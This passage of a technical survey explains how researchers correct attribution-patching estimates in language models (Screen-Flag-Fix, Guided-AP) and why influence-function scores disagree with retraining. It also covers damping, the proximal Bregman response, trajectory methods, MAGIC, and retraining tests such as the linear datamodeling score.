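In Zhang and Wang's *Screen-Flag-Fix* workflow, the researcher runs attribution patching on every component, flags those with high reliability scores and corrects only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 and the drink-giving task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute. In other tests, a threshold of 0.3 lowered the median error by only 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head lowered it by 72% to 90%.

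The 28% figure is hard to accept as a real saving, because the reliability score already contains the correction. Once a researcher has δᵀHδ for a component, correcting its estimate takes one addition. Flagging saves work only if computing the scores takes less work than a separate Hessian-vector product per component. Zhang and Wang describe getting all the corrections from one joint product, but that product gives component i the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over every component j, which mixes its own curvature with its interactions with all the others. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the median head's interactions had a combined size 5.8 times its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times among all 1,152.

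### Why a correction can cost more than a patch

The single-step correction raised the error on the top five heads from 22% to 47% for the long patches in Pythia-410M's drink-giving task. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. In theory, the largest possible error falls in proportion to 1/K². For the move from 6 to 0, where the true change is −0.498, one step gives −0.059, two give −0.338, three give −0.449 and six give −0.492. Five steps reduced the Pythia error to 18%. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% without correction, 8% with one step and 4% with five.

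On factual statements, errors were still 32% to 64% with five steps. Integrated gradients gave almost the same errors on the three models where Zhang and Wang ran both methods. Both methods should approach the true patching effect as the steps get shorter, so their agreement with each other but not with the reference suggests that much of the error on this task comes from something other than curvature. The patch being estimated may have differed in some way from the patch used for reference.

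The multi-step correction can also take longer than exact patching. Each intermediate point needs a run of the model with the component moved part of the way to its new value, whereas moving it the whole way gives the exact effect in one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time. On the drink-giving task in Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons per layer in five steps took 169 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125. A single-step correction took 19 seconds and left an error of 1.32%, while verifying the highest estimates took under 3 seconds and left 1.29%. If one estimate looks suspicious, it makes more sense to patch that component than to correct its estimate.

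### Learning the error from a small random sample

Zhang and colleagues' own method, *Guided-AP* (October 2026), uses exact runs to improve the estimates of components that it never patches. With a budget of 256 runs for one layer on one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of the estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
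3. Patch eight random components from each group and record the error of each estimate, which is the true effect minus the estimate.
4. Take the median of these 64 errors.
5. Spend the other 192 runs on the components with the highest estimates.
6. Use the exact effect for all 256 patched components, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The method works because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. It uses the median because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median would be 0.02 and the mean 0.096, so shifting by the mean would overcorrect most components. On the drink-giving task, using the mean instead of the median reduced the improvement from 17% to 5%.

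The fair baseline for Guided-AP is to spend the same runtime verifying more of the highest estimates. Compared with that baseline, Guided-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the drink-giving task, 26% on factual statements and 20% on subject-verb agreement, while patching fewer than 2% of the neurons in each layer. In the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it lowered the average error by between 11% and 24%.

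These improvements are in the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes. Both approaches found nearly all of the true top ten components, so neither was much better at identifying the important ones. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate also can't change the order of those estimates from most negative to most positive.

Whether the extra accuracy saves time depends on the task. To get the error below 1% on the drink-giving task, verification alone needed 2,416 runs per layer and took almost eight times as long as Guided-AP. On verb agreement, 32 runs were enough and verification was faster. On factual statements, Guided-AP's error was 1.2%, above the 1% target.

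Rounding also matters when effects are this small, because every effect is measured as a difference from the same unpatched score, and an error in that score shifts them all by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the final step of the reference runs at higher precision, the improvement on the drink-giving task fell from 17% to 10%. It returned to 16% when the runs used to fit the correction had the same precision.

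### Why the top of the list is a bad sample

Verifying the top 256 components also gives the errors of their estimates. Shifting the remaining estimates by the median of those errors needs no extra runs, but it raised the error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 1.93 times that of verification alone on the drink-giving task and 1.80 times on verb agreement. On verb agreement in Qwen3-32B, their figures imply that the error nearly quadrupled.

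The top-ranked components rank highest because their estimates are large, and large estimates tend to have large errors. A correction measured only on them can therefore be too large for the other components. A correction reduces an error only if it has the same sign and is less than twice as big. If the typical error is 0.3 at the top of the list and 0.01 in the rest, shifting the rest by 0.3 turns errors of 0.01 into errors of 0.29, even though the sign was right. Sampling from the whole list avoids this. Simple random sampling did about as well in Gemma-2-9B as sampling from eight groups, and 32 components were enough for most of the benefit.

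### Reusing errors from one prompt to the next

The error in a component's gradient estimate tends to recur across prompts, so researchers can also measure it on a few prompts and use it to correct estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads across 50 prompts, then averaged each measured head's errors and added the result to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual statements, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact runs on the new prompts, although only 13% and 18% of heads, respectively, had a correction. Estimating the average effects from the 1,600 measurements alone gave 6 to 15 times more error than correcting the gradient estimates.

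On the drink-giving task, the same procedure raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The likely reason is again the choice of sample. Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so some heads were measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large. The errors on those prompts may differ from the errors on other prompts. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would remove this bias. On verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from the procedure in either model.

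They also used past errors to decide which heads to patch on new prompts. This requires the expected absolute error, because errors of +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half average to zero but are worth correcting on every prompt. On the drink-giving task in Qwen3-8B, with 16 patches per prompt over 10,000 prompts, this method had 12% less error than patching the heads with the highest estimates, using the same total compute. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had 29% more error.

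Both uses require initial measurements, so they save computation only if the analysis covers enough prompts. In projections from measured computation, corrected averages reached that point after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the cases where they helped. Learning what to patch required between 900 and 24,000 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, verifying the highest estimates was better in every case.

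### Matching the method to the goal

| Goal | Rough budget | Choice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effects for a few hundred or thousand components | One run per component and prompt pair | Patch everything | Effects that appear only when components change together |
| The most important components | Hundreds of runs | Verify the highest estimates, after AtP* if there is only one prompt pair | Large effects with low estimates |
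| A limit on what the shortlist left out | Thousands of group runs | Patch random groups of the remaining components | Components that interact strongly with others |
| One suspicious estimate | One run | Patch the component instead of correcting for curvature | Interactions with other components |
| Accurate effect sizes across a layer on one prompt | About 256 runs per layer | Guided-AP with a random sample | Components whose errors are far from the median |
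| Average effects over thousands of prompts | About 1,600 runs on a few dozen prompts | Reuse each component's average error, measured on random prompts | Errors that change from prompt to prompt |

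## Why influence scores and retraining give different answers

If a chatbot starts giving harmful advice after fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations, its developer will want to know which conversations are responsible. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), the usual target is how the model would change if it were retrained without a given conversation (leave-one-out retraining). Measuring this for every conversation would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function instead scores every conversation using the existing model.

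Attribution patching has a clear reference experiment, but "retraining" can mean several things. A researcher can start from scratch or continue from the finished model, and can repeat the original run's random choices or draw new ones. Much of the dispute over influence functions comes from these differences.

### A case where the estimate works

Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. They add up to 50, so removing the 14 leaves nine numbers that add up to 36. The new mean is 4, so the true effect of the removal is −1.0.

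We can compute the influence estimate by treating the mean as a trained model with a single parameter θ, whose loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The mean is the θ with the lowest average loss. At θ = 5, the gradient of the loss on the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Reducing the 14's weight therefore lowers θ at a rate of 9 per unit of weight. Each number has a weight of 1/10, so the estimated effect of removing the 14 is −0.9.

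The estimate is a little too small because it uses the initial rate of change for the whole removal. Removing a weight of ε from the 14 changes the mean to (5 − 14ε)/(1 − ε). The slope of this curve is −9 at ε = 0 and about −11.1 at ε = 0.1, when the 14 is fully removed. For the mean of N numbers, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N times the true effect, so with a thousand numbers the error is 0.1%. The estimates rank the numbers by effect correctly for any N.

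### Deriving the influence function

The same steps work for any model. Let θ now stand for all of the model's parameters, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z. Training on examples z₁ to z_N looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

To give one example z less weight, minimise this instead:

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 0 gives back θ*, and setting it to 1/N cancels z's share of the average, which removes z. Call the minimiser θ(ε). The gradient (written ∇) is zero at a minimum, so

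∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, that derivative gives

H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is again a Hessian, but here it holds the second derivatives of J with respect to the parameters instead of the activations. Multiplying dθ/dε by 1/N gives the estimated change in the parameters when z is gone. Researchers usually want the effect on some behaviour, such as the loss on a test example z_t. The chain rule gives

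change in L(z_t) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z_t, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on z_t, so z helped the model with z_t. The derivation holds only if J is strongly convex and training has reached the minimum of J.

### Why the inverse Hessian needs approximating

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width. But the formula only uses the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient. Bae and colleagues describe two common ways to approximate this product using repeated Hessian-vector products. Conjugate gradients improves a guess step by step, while LiSSA adds up the terms of a series, usually computed on random batches of data. Researchers stop both early to save time. They can also compute the product once for the test example's gradient and reuse it, so that scoring each training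 example takes a single dot product.

A harder problem is that H⁻¹ may not exist. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that neural network Hessians are known to be non-invertible. The loss is flat along some directions, and before training has converged it can also curve downward. Researchers often switch to the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add *damping*, a small constant λ on the diagonal, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.001, damping hardly affects a direction with curvature 1, but in a direction with curvature 0.00001 it cuts the multiplier on the gradient from 100,000 to about 990.

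### The charge of fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining in progressively larger networks. They began with a tiny classifier of iris flowers, for which they could invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

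Results on larger networks were more erratic. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues retrained without each of the 40 highest-scoring examples for one test image. The correlation between influence scores and the measured effects of retraining was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In a related experiment on the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay didn't reliably improve the correlation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

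The correlations on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, were below 0.15, but they provide little evidence about the scores. Basu and colleagues retrained by continuing from the finished parameters for two more passes through the data with one image removed. When they ran the two extra passes without removing any image, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A shift of that size could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

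Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. However, their own scores covered only the last layer, which may explain part of the difference. They also showed two sets of scores that each had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the retraining results, even though one set was close to those results apart from scale and the other was far from them. But they too found that correlations fell sharply in larger networks. Their objections weaken Basu and colleagues' explanation more than the observation that scores and retraining often disagree.

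### Splitting the disagreement into five parts

Bae and colleagues ran a series of experiments leading from retraining from scratch to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and measured how far apart the model's outputs were in neighbouring experiments. The table gives the average distances for a small classifier of clothing images and a two-layer language model. The outputs of the two models have different scales, so distances are comparable only within a column.

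| Part | What differs between the two experiments | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from scratch, or continuing from the trained parameters | 2.968 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, or with a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | 0.385 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing to fit the data, or treating the present model as fully trained | 0.408 | 61.7 |
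| Linearisation error | The actual result, or a straight-line approximation of it | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An exact solution, or the one from LiSSA | 0.007 | 3.3 |

The proximity gap comes from damping, because adding λ to the Hessian is equivalent to penalising the squared distance from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises because researchers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If they then continue training without z, the parameters change because of the extra training as well as the removal of z.

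For logistic regression, a simple convex model, all five parts were 0.000. In the neural networks, the gaps were far larger than the errors. Even in the language model, which had the largest errors of any model tested, the errors made up about 5% of the summed distances.

Removing the three gaps leaves the experiment that the influence function does approximate, which Bae and colleagues call the *proximal Bregman response*. If θˢ stands for the present parameters, whether or not training has finished, it is the θ that minimises

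(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the current one. For squared-error loss, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The middle term favors parameters that do worse on z, while the other two terms keep the model's predictions and parameters close to their current values. When ε = 0, the optimum is θˢ, so the result doesn't include the effect of any extra training.

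Influence scores matched the proximal Bregman response much better than they matched retraining. Across five image classifiers trained on MNIST, their rank correlation with changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 for continued training, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response. Each correlation was computed from only 20 deletions, so the individual values are rough, but the contrast is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

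### What the reply rescues

Bae and colleagues found that solver error was a tiny part of the disagreement in networks similar to those Basu and colleagues tested, so a better solver would have done little for the latter. Their result also supports using influence scores when the question is about the present model. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images and ranked all the images by how much each affected the loss on itself. Inspecting the top 20% by proximal Bregman response uncovered over 80% of the bad labels, compared with about 20% for random inspection. Influence functions gave similar results with less computation.

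They also fairly criticize the reference experiment. If a model would have kept improving anyway, comparing it with a model trained for longer without z is a bad test of z's influence. So they continued training twice, once with z and once without it, and took the difference. On four datasets, this control raised the rank correlation with influence scores from a range of −0.14 to 0.57 to a range of 0.52 to 0.75. Experiments that retrain from an unfinished model should include this control.

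The reply doesn't help someone who needs to know what a fresh training run would produce, such as a developer deciding which documents to leave out of the next model's training data. A close match with the proximal Bregman response is no evidence about the result of retraining, because the response is defined to stay close to a model already trained on those documents. The definition also includes the damping constant λ, so two researchers who choose different values are estimating different quantities, even with the same model and data.

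### Negative results on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether influence methods traced the models' harmful responses to the harmful training examples.

With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, three influence methods ranked a harmful example as the most influential for Llama 2 in 92.5% to 95% of cases. When the number of harmless examples was increased to 230, their accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, no better than chance. A simpler method, which selects training examples whose internal representations resemble the test case's, was right 97.7% of the time.

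Li and colleagues counted an example as influential if it belonged to the harmful group. They did not measure the effect of removing individual examples, so these percentages are not errors against leave-one-out retraining. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since Llama 2 complied with 90.48% of harmful test prompts after training on a mixture that included them and 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone. But removing one of 20 similar examples might have changed very little, and matching representations is naturally good at finding text of the same kind.

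They suggest three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Their evidence for the weak link is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far (0.13) but had very different effects on safety. This is weak evidence against influence scores, which multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss and so depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. The concern about the Hessian has better support, because methods that used the Hessian often gave nearly the same results as a method that ignored it, so the approximate Hessians were contributing little.

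### Assuming the wrong optimizer

Later work follows the path that training took instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. These *trajectory-based* methods start from what one example did to one update and carry the effect forward. For an example z used at step s of a run with T steps, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that update is

η_s ∇L(z_t, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s).

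η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and H is the Hessian at the step given by its subscript. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient of z at the step when the model trained on it, carries the resulting change in the parameters through each later update, and converts what remains into a change in the test loss. It doesn't require an inverse Hessian.

But the formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Developers of language models mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with the true effect of skipping an example in one update and replaying the rest of the run. The table gives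 rank correlations for some of the models they trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
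| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in both language models. The diagnosis is convincing because the result reversed when Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. The SGD formula then reached a correlation of 0.707, and the AdamW formula only 0.047. Each formula works for the training procedure it describes, and neither is better in general.

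Even with the right optimizer, the estimates can be inaccurate, as the rows with high learning rates show. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as a linear function of the disturbance. This error is larger at each step when the learning rate is higher, and it builds up over more steps when more training remains. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. In GPT-2, doubling the training text from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001.

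This diagnosis covers trajectory-based methods and was tested on models with up to about a billion parameters. For the language models, Deng and colleagues also restricted the calculation to small random subsets of parameters, which may account for some of the remaining error. Their reference experiment skips a single update, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes the example from the whole run. The two are equivalent when training makes one pass through the data, but GPT-2 was trained for three passes, so an example skipped once could still affect the model in the other two.

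### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the entire training run as one function f(w), where w lists the weights of the training examples and f is the final loss on a test example. The influence function is the gradient of f with respect to w when every weight is 1. MAGIC computes this gradient by going through training backwards. At each step, it loads the saved state of the model and its optimizer, works out how the data weights affected that update, and passes the result to the previous step. The calculation is exact apart from rounding and automatically accounts for the optimizer.

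MAGIC predicts the result of dropping some examples by adding up their individual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this shortcut leaves out interactions between the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by dropping random subsets and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and observed losses across the subsets.

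With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, whereas the older methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

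MAGIC's estimates became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom dropped more data, up to 20%, because the linear approximation from the original run had to extrapolate further. The problem is milder in the example of the mean. Dropping any fifth of the numbers makes the estimated change in the mean a fifth too small, so the estimates still rank subsets of that size correctly. MAGIC's rank correlation fell, so its proportional error must have differed between subsets.

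These results change how to interpret the warm-start gap. Bae and colleagues also kept the starting parameters and original data order when they retrained from scratch, and found almost no correlation between the results and influence scores. MAGIC shows that a gradient can predict retraining from scratch under such conditions if it covers the whole training run. The older scores failed because they describe only what happens near the finished model. The comparison isn't exact, since Bae and colleagues removed single examples and Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds or more.

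For each test example, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. That is far less than retraining once for every training example, but it adds up for a developer with thousands of outputs to explain. The training procedure also has to be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the gradient, and many standard procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to start from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. MAGIC also predicts how one particular run would have turned out, which can differ from the average over runs with new random choices.

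### Numerical error or a different question

Someone who wants to know the effect of retraining from scratch can sort the disagreements as follows.

| Source of disagreement | Kind | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the solver early | Numerical error | More solver steps |
| Extrapolating along a straight line | Numerical error | Smaller removals, a lower learning rate or a shorter remaining run |
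| Using a formula for the wrong optimizer | Numerical error, because the target is the same | A formula that matches the training procedure |
| Damping | Change of question | A smaller λ |
| Unfinished training | Change of question, and a fault in retraining that lacks a control | Equal extra training with and without the example |
| Starting from the finished model | Change of question | Differentiating through the whole run, or retraining from scratch |
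| Predicting one run instead of the average | Change of question | Averaging over several runs |

Reducing numerical error can widen the difference between what an influence score measures and what retraining measures. When Bae and colleagues increased the damping, λ, the solver and linearisation errors shrank but the proximity gap grew. A researcher who tunes λ until the solver error is small may therefore get a more precise score that is further from the retraining result.

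## Choosing a retraining test for an influence ranking

Checking an influence ranking by retraining requires choosing what to change before training again, and a method can pass one test and fail another. In *Under the Influence*, keyword search, which ranks training texts by the words they share with a test sentence, was perfect at finding training sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", while the best influence method was right 30% of the time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and retrained. Removing the sentences picked by influence functions did more damage than removing those picked by keyword search.

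| What changes before retraining | What it tests | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one example | The effect of that example | One run per example, multiplied by the number of repeats | Random variation between runs usually hides the effect |
| Remove random subsets | Whether the scores predict the effects of typical mixtures of examples | One run per subset, often a few dozen | Almost never removes every example that teaches the same thing |
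| Remove the top of the ranking | Whether the top examples matter more than others as a group | One run per group, and as many again for controls | Can't separate a bad ranking from a behaviour with no concentrated source |
| Delete a family of data | How much the model depends on that kind of data | One run per family and repeat | Also changes the mix of the remaining data |
| Filter out a property | Whether the ranking finds examples with the property | Two runs, and labels for the whole corpus | Counts indirect evidence as a mistake |
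| Rewrite the selected examples | Whether the ranking finds good places to edit | One run per kind of edit, and new text | The score doesn't predict the effect of the new text |

### One example against the noise of training

Training runs on identical data can produce different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. The data determine the distribution, while the random starting parameters and batches determine which model is drawn. An example's influence is then the difference between the distribution when training includes the example and the distribution when it doesn't.

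Let X be the loss on a test case after training with the example, and Y the loss after training without it. *Mean influence* is E(X) − E(Y), the difference between the averages. Var(Y) − Var(X) is positive if removing the example makes the loss vary more between training runs. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other, so it also responds to changes in shape. These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point moved the average prediction furthest. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but changed the distribution more, because the predictions became much less certain.

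Retraining a model once may show little about the effect of removing one example. Suppose, for illustration, that the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing the example changes the average loss by 0.0001. With n runs that include the example and n that leave it out, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.01 × √(2/n). For the effect to be twice the standard error, n has to be 80,000.

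Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test, and that influence scores can be right even when they match its results poorly. This weakens some of the negative results on influence functions, but a test this noisy can't support the scores either.

Retraining with the original run's starting parameters and data order, as in the tests of MAGIC, removes the noise from varying them, but the result applies only to that run.

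### Random subsets and the linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a larger effect to measure. The researcher draws M random subsets of the training data, R₁ to R_M, and retrains without each one. If τᵢ is the estimated rise in the test loss from removing example i, the predicted rise for subset Rⱼ is

pⱼ = Σ τᵢ, summed over every example i in Rⱼ.

The observed rise, oⱼ, is the test loss of the model retrained without Rⱼ minus that of the original model. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), by which Ilyas and Engstrom judged MAGIC, is then

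LDS = Spearman[(p₁, …, p_M), (o₁, …, o_M)].

For example, suppose four training examples, A to D, have scores of 7, 3, 1 and −2, in thousandths of a unit of loss. The researcher removes each possible pair and retrains, with these invented results:

| Removed | Predicted rise | Observed rise | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
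| A and D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B and D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is 1 − 6 × 4/(6 × 35) = 0.89. Researchers usually repeat this for several test cases and report the mean or median.

LDS ignores the size of the predictions, as any rank correlation does, and it also tests redundant data poorly. Suppose ten documents teach the same fact and each retraining run leaves out a random 1% of the data. The chance that a run leaves out all ten is about 10⁻²⁰, so the test will almost certainly never measure what happens when the fact disappears from the training data. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still predict the effect of removing all ten documents wrongly.

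### A ranking that holds for 100 steps of one run

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. They tested the models on 200 problems that require addition followed by multiplication. The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never the reverse. They scored blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run.

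For a model with 86 million parameters, the full run took 30,518 steps, and the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. Each LDS comes from just 12 subsets, so neither is distinguishable from zero, though a method with a true LDS near 0.9 would be very unlikely to score this low. Because capped scores are no longer exact derivatives, the result is evidence against capping but leaves open whether exact scores for the full run would have worked.

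Scores for short windows of training did far better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, continued training for 100 steps from each, and scored only those steps. They then repeated each window 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the four windows and 0.86 in the other, where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. In the smaller model, accuracy fell quickly as the windows got longer. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400.

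A simpler score, the dot product of a block's gradient and the test gradient at the starting checkpoint, rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Those ratings look sensible, but the score's LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, so a plausible list of influential examples is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and rankings from different random seeds agreed no better. Using such a ranking to choose individual documents for the next model would be almost the same as choosing at random.

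Patterns across kinds of data did carry over. Two families of arithmetic text stood out: worked examples, which solve a problem step by step, and primitive facts, which state single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176. When the skill first appeared, both families were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and the same was true among the most harmful 5%. The scores therefore don't establish whether either family helped on balance.

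### Deleting a whole family

Lee and colleagues removed each family and retrained from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared. Each run left out 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and made eight passes over the rest. A control removed 3,200 blocks at random. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
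| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Some of the web text | 163 |

The fall from 148 to 0 is too large to be noise, but models trained without worked examples may have failed to learn the arithmetic, the layout of an answer, or both, because worked examples were the only family in the same format as the test. Primitive facts were in a different format, and models trained without them still solved 22 fewer problems. The gain from removing web text is harder to interpret, because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

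This test ranked the four arithmetic families in the same order as their share of the most helpful blocks. With only 24 possible orders, that agreement could be luck, and the results for code traces and verbal procedures were not significantly different from the control. Training for eight passes without an entire family is also a much larger change than the scores describe. Deleting a family is a poor test of the scores' accuracy, but it is a direct test for a developer who is considering dropping a source of data.

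### Filtering out a property

*Under the Influence* describes a test that uses retraining to establish what an influence ranking should find. The researchers picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every training sentence that their filters identified as having it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. For each test item that the first model got right and the second got wrong, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property. For grammar, each item was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one.

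The table compares the best result of three influence methods with that of BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there are") | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?" (word order in questions) | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (words that need a negative) | Up to 51% | Worse |
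| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

Keyword search probably did so well on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, which also defines the property. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a similar advantage when they taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were the source. An influence method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. Keyword search remained strong throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. Since keyword search needs no access to the model, any influence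 method should have to beat it.

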